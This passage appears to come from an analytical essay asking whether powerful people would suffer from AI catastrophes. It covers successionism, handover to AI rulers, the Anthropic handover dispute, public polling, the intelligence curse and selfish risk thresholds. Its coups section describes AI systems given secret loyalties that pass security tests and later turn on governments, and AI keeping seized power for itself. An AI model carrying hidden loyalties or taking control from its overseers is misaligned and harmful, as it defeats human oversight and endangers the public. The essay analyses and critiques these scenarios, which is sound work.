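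Even convinced successionists should object to a careless rush. Alexander describes how an AI with no inner experience could kill everyone and turn the galaxy into paperclips. That would be a disaster by Faggella's standard, since the flame would go out. Alexander expects the default outcome to lie somewhere between this and a galaxy of thoughtful robots who remember us fondly. He concludes that creating a successor worth having would take deliberate work, the same work needed to trust an AI with decisions about humanity's fate.

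*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay about why such ideas spread, makes the related complaint that successionists often argue only that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then write as if they had shown that the succession we are likely to get is good. The essay also questions whether succession would be legitimate. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would have to get their way by force or trickery.

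### How many successionists build AI?

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes one of Faggella's meetings, which Sigal Samuel attended at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The meeting was invitation-only, and Samuel had to agree to name only the keynote speakers. Guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and staff of think tanks that directly shape US policy on AI. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told the group that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving at all, because AIs had learned from human text and so, in a sense, the human spirit would live on.

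This is direct evidence that at least one person at a leading company accepts human extinction, but it is less clear how deeply. People sometimes exaggerate over cocktails, and someone who accepts that humanity will eventually end might not accept it happening next year.

The guest list is weaker evidence, because people also go to meetings to listen or to disagree. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, spoke there in favour of keeping AI as a tool, and Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Other guests hoped to preserve some version of humanity by merging it with machines. One of them, a biologist, thought only a select group would make it through the transition, which would be a catastrophe for everyone else but presumably not for anyone who expected to be selected.

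Alexander doubts that even the selected few would get much out of merging. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any period in which human-machine hybrids outperform AI to be similarly brief.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told the *Journal* that AI researchers regularly talked at dinners and parties about humanity getting out of the way. He thought few of them believed it, but that those who did held very influential positions. Such talk could be common even if few believe it, since people enjoy discussing shocking ideas they don't hold.

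A figure of 5 to 10% of AI developers also circulates, but no known survey supports it, and neither Lanier's remark nor Samuel's account of the meeting includes a percentage. Even a well-run survey would have trouble confirming a number that low. If perhaps 4% of answers are insincere, as the essay on dark traits allowed, those answers could make up most of a 5% result. The wording would matter even more. Many people might say it would be acceptable for humanity's distant descendants to be digital, but far fewer would say the same of AI killing everyone now alive, and a researcher could report either answer as support for replacement.

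If the figure were right, most large projects would employ several successionists. If 5% of developers were successionists and companies assigned them to teams at random, a team of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one. At 10%, the chance would be 88%. But one researcher usually can't decide what a company builds, so employing successionists would not be like giving each of them Torres's button. They would have more influence as founders, chief scientists or investors, or if there were enough of them that colleagues stopped objecting.

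Investors who support e/acc may simply want faster technology and have no view on whether humanity should survive it, so their support alone doesn't show that they want AI to replace humanity. For example, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company.

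Views also change. Musk took humanity's side against Page in 2015. By 2026 he was calling humanity a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. He thought humanity would have done its job very well if superintelligence went on to reach the stars. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) takes this to mean that Musk has accepted that humanity may be superseded. But Musk has also backed technology to augment the human brain and help people keep some advantage, so it is hard to say what he now wants.

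*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why people who build AI might be especially drawn to successionism. Most of them know the arguments that AI could end very badly, and they are speeding it up anyway. Hardly anybody can bear to see themselves as a villain, and believing that replacement by AI is a noble outcome resolves the conflict. The essay predicts that this pressure will be greatest close to the arrival of human-level AI and among people closest to the work. If so, successionism would spread fastest among the people most able to act on it.

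There are no data behind this prediction. The essay also acknowledges that developers have more popular ways to feel better, such as believing that the good guys need to get there first or that the risk isn't very high. One commenter objected that you could write much the same essay about belief in AI risk, and that it is bad form to offer psychological explanations for opponents' views before answering them.

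### The argument for handover

Handover doesn't require anybody to die, and its supporters can claim to be on humanity's side. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, makes the fullest case. The pseudonymous writer, then a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, argues that AIs could be better than people at making important decisions in three respects:

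- Virtue. Evolution shaped humans without any regard for morality, while developers can aim directly at compassion and honesty.
- Competence. Superintelligent AIs would be better at hard questions, such as how to divide up the resources of space without squandering them in competition.
- Speed. When technology is advancing very fast, some threats may require a decision sooner than any human could make one.

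Bentham's Bulldog writes that the best future for humanity "involves us being disempowered in some sense", but does not want to hand anything over to AIs yet. There should first be strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives. They should also be good at moral philosophy, willing to revise their values and consistent in their preferences, and they should have proved themselves on smaller jobs, such as running a company.

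A decent person might want to hand control to AIs because they expect a human-run future to achieve very little of what is possible. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future in which AIs pursue a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future in which humans muddle along would have less than a tenth of that, or less than 1% of the best possible value. Anyone who believed this would think that refusing a handover threw away nearly everything, and might tolerate a good deal of danger to get one.

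The guesses depend heavily on the value of enormous numbers of happy digital minds in distant parts of space. People who mainly care about humans on Earth have much less to gain. Bentham's Bulldog offers them a deal in which humans keep the nearby resources and AIs manage the rest.

Alexander's defence is simpler. He describes five versions of handover, including "President Claude" and "Parliament of Angels". Teslo thinks Alexander prefers "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned (that is, has the values they hoped to give it), and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Given those assumptions, it is hard to say what could go wrong. If people would be better off in charge, a wise and benevolent AI would know that and put them back in charge.

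The main reply is that people may never be justified in assuming that such an AI is benevolent. Teslo asks how they could establish it. An AI that was much better than humans at argument could make a bad plan sound wonderful, so its ability to convince us would be poor evidence that it was good. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* points out that versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded some users to become emotionally dependent on them and to campaign for AI rights, even though those versions had not made much progress in moral philosophy.

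Teslo also asks when most of humanity would get to consent. Bentham's Bulldog compares handover to voters giving power to politicians in a representative democracy. But voters can dismiss politicians, and humans couldn't dismiss the AIs after a lasting handover. The requirement that AIs stay willing to change their values doesn't solve this, because it lets the AIs reconsider their values without letting humans reconsider the handover.

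This objection is much weaker against an arrangement that people could cancel. A government that let AI run the power grid but could take back control would be delegating a job, which is not handover in the sense used here. The difficult cases are in between, where people could cancel the arrangement in theory but no longer understand the system well enough to risk doing so.

### Teslo's estimate of 30 to 40%

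Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, published *Handing over humanity* on 11 November 2026. It opens with a remark by a man who builds AI at one of the big companies and expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told Teslo, but he thought it was too late to stop superintelligence and could see no other option. He was more afraid that everyone would die than that a superintelligence would rule.

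Teslo found this way of thinking common. According to Parekh, she estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at those companies.

The estimate comes from a few weeks of conversations and is best treated as an informed newcomer's impression. The people who talk to a writer about the fate of humanity are not a random sample, and friends and colleagues tend to share opinions. Even with a random sample, estimating a figure of about 35% to within five percentage points would take roughly 350 interviews.

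The category is also very broad, since it includes both people who would welcome a benevolent AI ruler and people like the man in Teslo's opening, who is resigned to one because he fears something worse. Only the first group has handover as a goal. The AI safety community and AI developers are also different groups. The safety community includes academics, policy researchers and campaigners who have never built a frontier model, and many developers don't work on safety.

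Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, overstates Teslo's claim. He cites Teslo as estimating that 30 to 40% of the community "supports handover", but that figure also included people who were resigned to it. Williams had argued in October that handover is a mainstream position in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has many members in AI safety and at Anthropic. His view gives Teslo's impression some support, but he is not an impartial observer. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) calls on humanists to take the lead from a movement he considers too open to handing the future to AI.

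So we can't tell from the estimate whether the true share is 15% or 50%. But the estimate makes it hard to believe that handoverists are as rare as people who want everyone dead, because a newcomer would not expect to meet many omnicidal people in three weeks.

### The dispute over Anthropic

Two weeks after Teslo's essay, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that people will cede authority to superintelligent AI, and that doing so safely would often be the right choice. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions. She also mentioned an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

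Much of Mills's article was about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February 2026 interview, he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But Mills also quoted him as saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

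Rivals publicly disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe in surrendering human free will to AI, and called the suggestion "absurd". He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never trade away self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished between AI governing people and AI carrying out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human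 control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its story.

Williams doesn't believe the denial. He thinks one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. One example may be Tom Brown, a co-founder. Based on a 2025 interview, Parekh lists him as expecting a "handoff", though Brown could expect one without wanting it.

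Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disagrees with Williams about the record. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the denial matches everything else he knows Amodei has said in public. The closest he found to a contradiction was the 2023 slide, and he doubts that it went through full corporate approval. He also thinks that "top AI executives" in the Axios story mostly meant executives at OpenAI.

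On the evidence so far, Mowshowitz has the better case about Amodei. The quoted remarks are about particular kinds of decision, and the 2024 passage describes one possible economy. Nobody has produced a statement by Amodei that AI should govern. But the denial does little to refute what Mills reported about employees, since a chief executive can speak only for his own beliefs. And "some employees" could mean twenty people or a thousand.

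Everyone involved also had something to gain. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its competitors benefit if voters think Anthropic wants AI to rule them. The executives' statements show that they all think it wise to oppose handover in public, but are weaker evidence of what anyone privately hopes for.

### Rejecting handover without another plan

Mowshowitz's own criticism applies to nearly all the companies, whose position he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most of their leaders know that handover is unwanted and a poor solution, but have nothing better. Every alternative he has seen is either worse or would soon fall apart, except not building superintelligence in the first place.

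The strongest counterexample he discusses comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Trustworthy systems would stay ahead of untrustworthy ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. But Barak thinks the current path leads to a quick loss of control, and his plan requires a limit on the rate of progress that he doesn't know how to set. Amodei has said that developers should keep meaningful human supervision over AI that builds more AI, and that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses. His position addresses the next few years more than who rules once machines far surpass us.

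Mowshowitz may be wrong that no stable alternative exists, since people have only recently begun to look hard for one. If he is right, the number of people who say they favour handover matters less than it seems. A developer who sincerely opposes handover but keeps building superintelligence with no other outcome in mind is at least risking it. A developer who also believes that AI rule is inevitable, a view so common that Dean Ball of OpenAI calls it the "silent consensus", is close to accepting handover.

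### What the public wants

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 people, chosen to be representative of American adults, about the futures AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026) summarises the answers in *Building an unpopular world*.

| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
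| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Chance alone could shift the results of a sample this size by about two points in either direction. The wording of the question shifts them more, since 67% view an AI-run future negatively but only 59% reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Some of the remaining 41% are unsure rather than in favour. On the question about work, for example, 15% were unsure and only 20% welcomed the idea.

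Teslo stresses that large majorities disliked these scenarios even though they were the hopeful ones, in which nobody goes extinct. A handoverist could object that few people have thought about a superintelligence that had passed every test Bentham's Bulldog proposes. Perhaps some of them would feel differently about one that had.

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found similar attitudes in an October 2026 poll of US adults, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. On the speed of development, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

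People can call a goal important without giving anything up for it, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The poll also had no question about a benevolent AI ruler. Even so, these numbers give little evidence of a large constituency for handover. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another study from the same month in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

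### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1 holds up well for the American public. Few Americans want to lose control of the future to AI, even a kind one, and there is no sign that many want humanity to go extinct. All these polls are American, so they don't show what people elsewhere want.

Very few AI developers seem to want human extinction. Some accept it, but nobody knows how many. The evidence consists of a handful of named people, one unnamed researcher and Lanier's impression. AI researchers as a group seem more worried than eager. In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of them favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That survey is a better guide to researchers in general than to the people who run the leading companies.

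Premise 1 is doubtful among developers when the catastrophe in question is a lasting loss of human control. A substantial minority of the people closest to the technology appear to favour AI rule or be resigned to it, even if Teslo's figure is too high by half. They wouldn't call this outcome a catastrophe, and they might be right if the AI turned out as they hope. But people who don't consider an outcome catastrophic won't take care to avoid it, and those who expect to live comfortably under a benevolent AI have no selfish reason to oppose its rule.

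## Would the powerful suffer from the outcomes they bring about?

Premise 2, that the powerful would suffer from a catastrophe too, is true of extinction, which would kill presidents and chief executives along with everyone else. But the definition of a catastrophic outcome also covers lasting severe harm to most people, which some people could escape. A general who becomes dictator for life could come out of such a catastrophe safer and more powerful than before, and so could an investor who owns the machines that put everyone else out of work.

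### Shared and unshared harms

Self-interest gives the powerful a reason to prevent harms that would reach them along with everyone else. But some harms fall on most people and leave a few better off. Those who expect to gain from such a harm have no self-interested reason to prevent it, and may have a reason to cause it.

| Outcome | Who loses | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Everyone | Nobody |
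| Lasting AI control over surviving humans | Everyone loses control, including the elites | Perhaps people who would be content under AI rule |
| Permanent dictatorship | Nearly everyone, including most of the old elite | The ruler and a small circle |
| Mass poverty after automation | People who live by their work | Owners of AI, land, energy and other capital |
| Comfort without political power | Most people | Those who keep the power |

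Unshared harms are common in history. Slave owners profited from slavery for centuries, and self-interest gave them little reason to end it.

People could reasonably disagree about whether comfort without power is a catastrophe. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what happens to ordinary people once AI can do their jobs, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) describe it as the best case if nobody intervenes. They imagine a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone has a high standard of living but people without capital can no longer affect the wider world. Its citizens would not obviously be severely harmed, but they would depend permanently on the goodwill of people they could not remove from power, and that goodwill might not last.

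### Why rulers share power

Rulers need other people's support to stay in power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues built selectorate theory on this fact in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader must keep. The coalition consists of millions of voters in a democracy and perhaps a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship. The leader can reward only the coalition, with cash and contracts, or provide public goods such as clean water, which benefit everyone.

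Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend, and a water system costing that much would be worth $500 to each citizen. If the coalition has 1,000 members, the leader can instead give them $1 million each, and they will prefer the money. If it has 5 million members, the money comes to only $200 each, so they will prefer the water system. At 2 million members, the two options are worth the same to them. The leader is equally selfish in every case, but treats the public well only when the coalition is large.

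Technology can change how many people a ruler needs. Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), a study of how competition shapes states. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors dominated the battlefield. Iron made it possible to arm a large part of the population, and mass infantry replaced the chariots. Power became less centralised, and economic inequality fell.

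Soldiers can also refuse orders. A coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because members of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

### The resource curse

Countries that live on oil or minerals are the nearest existing example of governments that don't get their income from their people's work. Political scientists call these countries' troubles the resource curse. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross estimated that oil states were 50% more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers, and more than twice as likely to have civil wars.

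Researchers dispute whether oil is the cause. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, some back to 1800, and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship in the long run. Countries with weak institutions may simply have fewer other industries, so oil makes up more of their income.

The rulers of Oman and Equatorial Guinea used similar resource incomes very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare the two countries. Both were desperately poor in the early 1970s, both then had one autocrat for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell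 only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's entourage kept the oil money.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers put their own survival first, and that some build welfare states because they face a credible threat of revolt. On this account, Oman's sultan had a selfish reason to be generous. Drago and Laine doubt that such generosity would continue under advanced AI, since a state that can detect nearly every plot and put down an uprising with autonomous drones has much less to fear from its people.

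Democracies have a better record. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. This is encouraging for the democracies where the leading American AI companies operate. But only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from oil, so it still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes.

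### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think that AI able to replace most workers would put governments and large companies in the position of an oil state. They call this the intelligence curse, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Powerful organisations need people today. Workers produce profits and tax revenue, voters can remove governments, and crowds can threaten regimes.
2. It therefore pays to look after people. A government that builds schools collects more tax later, and a company that needs programmers gives them high salaries and free meals.
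3. AI learns to do the work better and more cheaply. Companies stop hiring junior staff, then lay people off from the bottom upwards, because competitors that did so would undercut them.
4. Governments come to rely on taxing AI companies and the businesses that use AI, and much less on taxing wages.
5. Spending on people no longer earns a return. Strikes stop working too, because nobody needs the strikers.
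6. AI also takes over policing, fighting and administration, so rulers no longer depend on people who might refuse an order.

This could happen without a malevolent leader, though one would make it worse. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than the resource curse because oil, unlike AI, runs out and needs people to extract it. They suggest tracking the sources of government revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

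The share of a government's revenue that comes from natural resources is a useful measure of exposure, but it doesn't reliably predict how people fare. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to the share Norway gets from oil, yet nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day.

Drago and Laine argue that if people lost their wages and could no longer buy anything, the wealthy and the state could replace them as companies' customers. Companies would trade land, energy, robots and computing power with each other, and the economy would produce whatever their owners wanted, such as a colony on Mars. That seems possible, but many members of today's elite would lose. For example, the owner of a chain of cafés would be ruined while the landlord prospered. Drago and Laine also expect some boards to replace their chief executives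 with AI, and elites might lose control by gradually delegating it to AI.

Retired people are a better counterexample. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, largely because they vote. If votes can protect people who do little paid work, mass unemployment might not leave the unemployed powerless. But pensioners live among workers, who expect to retire one day and whose cooperation the government still needs. Nobody has seen whether elections still constrain governments when almost all voters are economically unnecessary.

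### Tao Lin's interview

In November 2026 Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher, gave an interview to Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He said he expected almost everyone to lose their current job, move briefly to another occupation and then become permanently unemployable, relying on the state for money. When the interviewer said this would make people angry, Lin agreed and, according to Teslo, said that "people should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI". But he did not expect to face that anger, because "we live in a bubble" and he would never meet the people who felt it.

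The remarks spread quickly and can easily sound indifferent. Teslo also reads them more kindly, as what you would expect from someone working in a small group of similar people who badly want to get the technology right.

The rest of the interview supports the kinder reading. Free Press Journal's *All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable* (2026) reports that Lin wanted AI companies to cut their research to about a quarter of its current pace to allow more time for safety. He works on blocking harmful requests to Anthropic's models, but his forecast was personal, not the company's position. He also said the job losses would not come overnight, because replacing physical labour would mean building billions of robots. He put the chance that AI would eventually remove humanity from the equation at about 20%.

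Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become "Permanently Unemployable"*, is much less charitable. He considers the evidence of mass job losses thin and points out that Lin spoke days before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Anthropic's employees own shares, and frightening claims about AI make its product sound powerful. The conflict of interest is real, but Lin also called for Anthropic to do research at a quarter of the speed, which would be unlikely to raise its share price.

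Werdmuller (2026) argues in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon* that workers lose their jobs when AI is good enough and cheap enough for somebody to decide that replacing them is profitable, even if it isn't better than they are. He calls this "an entirely human decision". The person who makes it is usually not among those who lose their jobs. Lin's remark about the bubble suggests that the people building AI may not even have to face the anger, though one researcher's comment can't show how common that attitude is.

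### AI-enabled coups

A dictatorship could arrive much faster than the intelligence curse, which could take years and needs no conspiracy. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways AI would make this easier.

- A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The refusal that helped defeat the Moscow coup would then be impossible.
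- People leading an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test, enter service and later turn on the government.
- A few insiders could have exclusive access to AI far better than humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use it to gain power until nobody could resist them.

The winning coalition, selectorate theory's term for the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, could shrink to almost nobody. The plotter would need computers, robots and electricity, but would not have to share power with the people who used to carry out orders.

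The argument depends on AI systems that are very capable and willing to help. Developers might train the systems to refuse, but a plotter who controlled the training could remove the refusals. Soldiers might keep control of the weapons, though a government that feared a rival's faster, automated army would be under pressure to automate its own.

One reason for a selfish plotter to be cautious is that the AI might keep the power for itself. Someone who uses AI instead of people to seize power has to trust it with force, and few humans would be left to restrain it if it had hidden aims. The plotter could then suffer the harm they meant only for others.

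### Could the winners afford to be generous?

The most hopeful reply is that AI could make the world so rich that looking after everyone would cost the AI's owners very little. The world now produces very roughly $14,000 per person per year, so paying that much to each of 8 billion people every year would take all of its output, about $112 trillion. If output grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, the payments would take a tenth of it. Whoever controlled the rest would still have nine times today's world output.

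If the world economy grew tenfold, giving everyone today's world average output per person would take about a tenth of it. Most people now live on less than that average, so most would become richer. A tenth is also a modest share, since many rich countries already collect a third or more of their output in tax. The share would be larger if people expected more. Average output per person in the United States is about six times the world average, and giving everyone that much would take around six-tenths of the larger economy.

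Some people in the industry seem willing to give. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity and saying that all the co-founders had done so. Mark (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher says AI could make nearly everyone unemployable* that Anthropic's policy framework discusses basic income and sharing AI-generated wealth. Few people are purely selfish, and even a mildly kind elite might give away a tenth of its wealth, though a purely selfish one wouldn't.

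However, somebody has to decide to pay. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could have afforded to spend as Oman's did, but they kept the money. Drago and Laine point out that greed has no natural stopping point. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which attributes every large past reduction in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. But a basic income need not reduce inequality much, so this history is less discouraging than it sounds. The owners in the example could pay a basic income and still be far richer relative to everyone else than the rich are today.

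Borders are a bigger obstacle, because if a few countries own most of the AI, most of the people who need payments will be foreigners who can't vote there. Rich countries give less than 0.5% of their national income in foreign aid.

Competition could also discourage countries from sharing their wealth. Suppose growth depends on how much a country reinvests, and a country that reinvests everything doubles its output each year. A rival that gives away a tenth of that investment grows by 90% a year instead, and after ten years the first country's economy is about two-thirds larger. At ordinary growth rates of around 3%, giving away the same fraction would leave a gap of only about 3% after ten years. So the faster AI makes economies grow, the more reluctant a government that fears its rivals may be to share.

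Timing is also a problem. Drago and Laine expect office jobs to disappear first, while the explosive growth needed to fund a generous basic income would come only with general-purpose robots. Millions of people could lose their wages years before the world became ten times richer.

Even if the payments arrived, they would replace people's income but not their bargaining power. An heir or successor could stop the payments, and the recipients couldn't strike in response because they would have no work to withhold.

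### Relatives, reputation and rivals

Powerful people usually care about their families, which gives even a selfish person some stake in the world after their death. This is a strong reason to avoid extinction, but a much weaker reason to avoid harms that fall only on other people, because the family would probably be on the winning side. Drago and Laine imagine a future in which people explain someone's high status by saying that an uncle once worked at OpenAI. A parent who foresaw this might try harder to join the new aristocracy, though a more cautious parent would remember that families also fall from power and would want laws that protect the losers.

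Many leaders also want people to admire them, and a person with more money than they can spend may care about little else. But this desire restrains someone only if they hear from the people they harm and care what those people think. A dictator who controls the media can arrange to hear praise, and someone who lives comfortably apart from those people may care mainly about the opinions of colleagues.

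Rivalry is the best of these protections. A permanent dictatorship would be a disaster for nearly all of the present elite, because generals, judges, billionaires and the heads of competing companies would lose their independence. Each therefore has a selfish reason to stop the others from seizing power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose measures that would strengthen this check. AI projects would let several independent groups use their most advanced systems and would audit those systems for secret loyalties, and governments would buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier.

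The check fails if one group gets far enough ahead, or if nobody discovers the secret loyalties in time. It also protects elites from each other more reliably than it protects the public from elites. For example, ten companies could keep any one of them from ruling and still share an economy that didn't need anyone else.

Uncertainty about who will end up with power might extend the protection further. If 1,000 people had a serious claim to power and only ten would end up holding it, their average chance would be 1%. A selfish person who believed those were their odds would want courts, elections and a guaranteed income for the losers, because they would probably lose. But people who have already beaten long odds to become powerful may think their chances are better than average.

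## How much risk of death would a purely selfish person accept?

A purely selfish person could reasonably accept some chance of dying now in return for a good chance of living much longer. Anyone who refuses the risk will still die of something else within a few decades, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing. Selfish leaders might therefore risk a catastrophe that would kill them too, contrary to premise 3.

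### The risk threshold

Suppose someone has to choose between launching a superintelligence today and never launching it. Let U0 be the value of the rest of their life without the AI, and U1 its value if the AI succeeds, and count immediate death as zero. If the launch kills everyone with probability *p*, launching is worth (1 − *p*) × U1 to them. They should prefer it when that is more than U0, which means when *p* is below

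p* = 1 − U0/U1

A purely selfish person's risk threshold is the highest chance of catastrophe at which they would still go ahead. If success would double the value of the rest of their life, the threshold is 50%.

To put a number on it, suppose that success brings unlimited life, that each year of it is as good as a year now, and that the person would otherwise live exactly *T* more years. Most people also care somewhat less about distant years than about the next one. If they discount the future at a yearly rate *r*, a year that lies *t* years ahead is worth e^(−rt) as much as a year now. Adding up the years gives U0 = (1 − e^(−rT))/r and U1 = 1/r, so the threshold becomes

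p* = e^(−rT)

This is the share of an unlimited life's value that comes after the date when the person would otherwise have died.

| Years left without AI | Threshold at a 2% discount rate | Threshold at a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 61% |
| 25 | 61% | 29% |
| 40 | 45% | 14% |
| 60 | 30% | 5% |

Even the lowest figure in the table, 5%, is far above the risk that people accept from a medicine or an airline. The thresholds also differ greatly by age. At a 5% discount rate, a leader with 25 years left should accept a 15% chance of extinction, while a new employee with 60 years left should refuse it because they have more years to lose.

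The threshold is higher still if life after success is also better. At the 5% discount rate, the person with 60 years left would accept a risk of about 52% if each year were twice as good, up from 5%. Life might improve that much for someone who is poor or in pain, but this is less likely for a healthy billionaire, unless they expect the launch to make them the most admired or powerful person in history.

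### What money is worth

Most elites are already rich, so it matters how much of the gamble's appeal comes from money. The economist Charles Jones worked this out in two models. In the first, from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), an AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending the world in each year of use, and the decision is how long to run it.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under one common assumption, logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With a 1% yearly risk, it is then best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and has a one in three chance of killing them all. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to run it at all.

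Many economists think that extra consumption loses its value faster than this. In the next version of the model, well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become. With the yearly risk back at 1%, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

The second model is closer to the threshold above, because the whole risk comes at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. The columns for lower mortality show the results if AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

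| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| Fast | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| Very fast | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Jones's figures are for a planner who maximises the welfare of everyone, including people not yet born. They also hold for a selfish person who discounts their own future at 1% a year, because the equations are the same.

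In the middle row, the average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that infinite wealth could give, so even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7%. Someone who consumes a hundred times as much is so close to that maximum that infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most about 0.14%. If the AI also halved their death rate, they would accept a risk of up to about 25%.

A billionaire who understood the danger would therefore be foolish to risk death for more money, at least if the money was only for spending. Self-interest is a much weaker deterrent when the possible reward is a longer life. As Jones puts it, lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, and being rich does not make extra years any less valuable.

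### The case for speed

Bostrom, who has warned about human extinction for more than two decades, has written the most detailed argument for accepting a large risk of it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

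His simplest model does not discount the future. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If AI kept everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would still be 33%.

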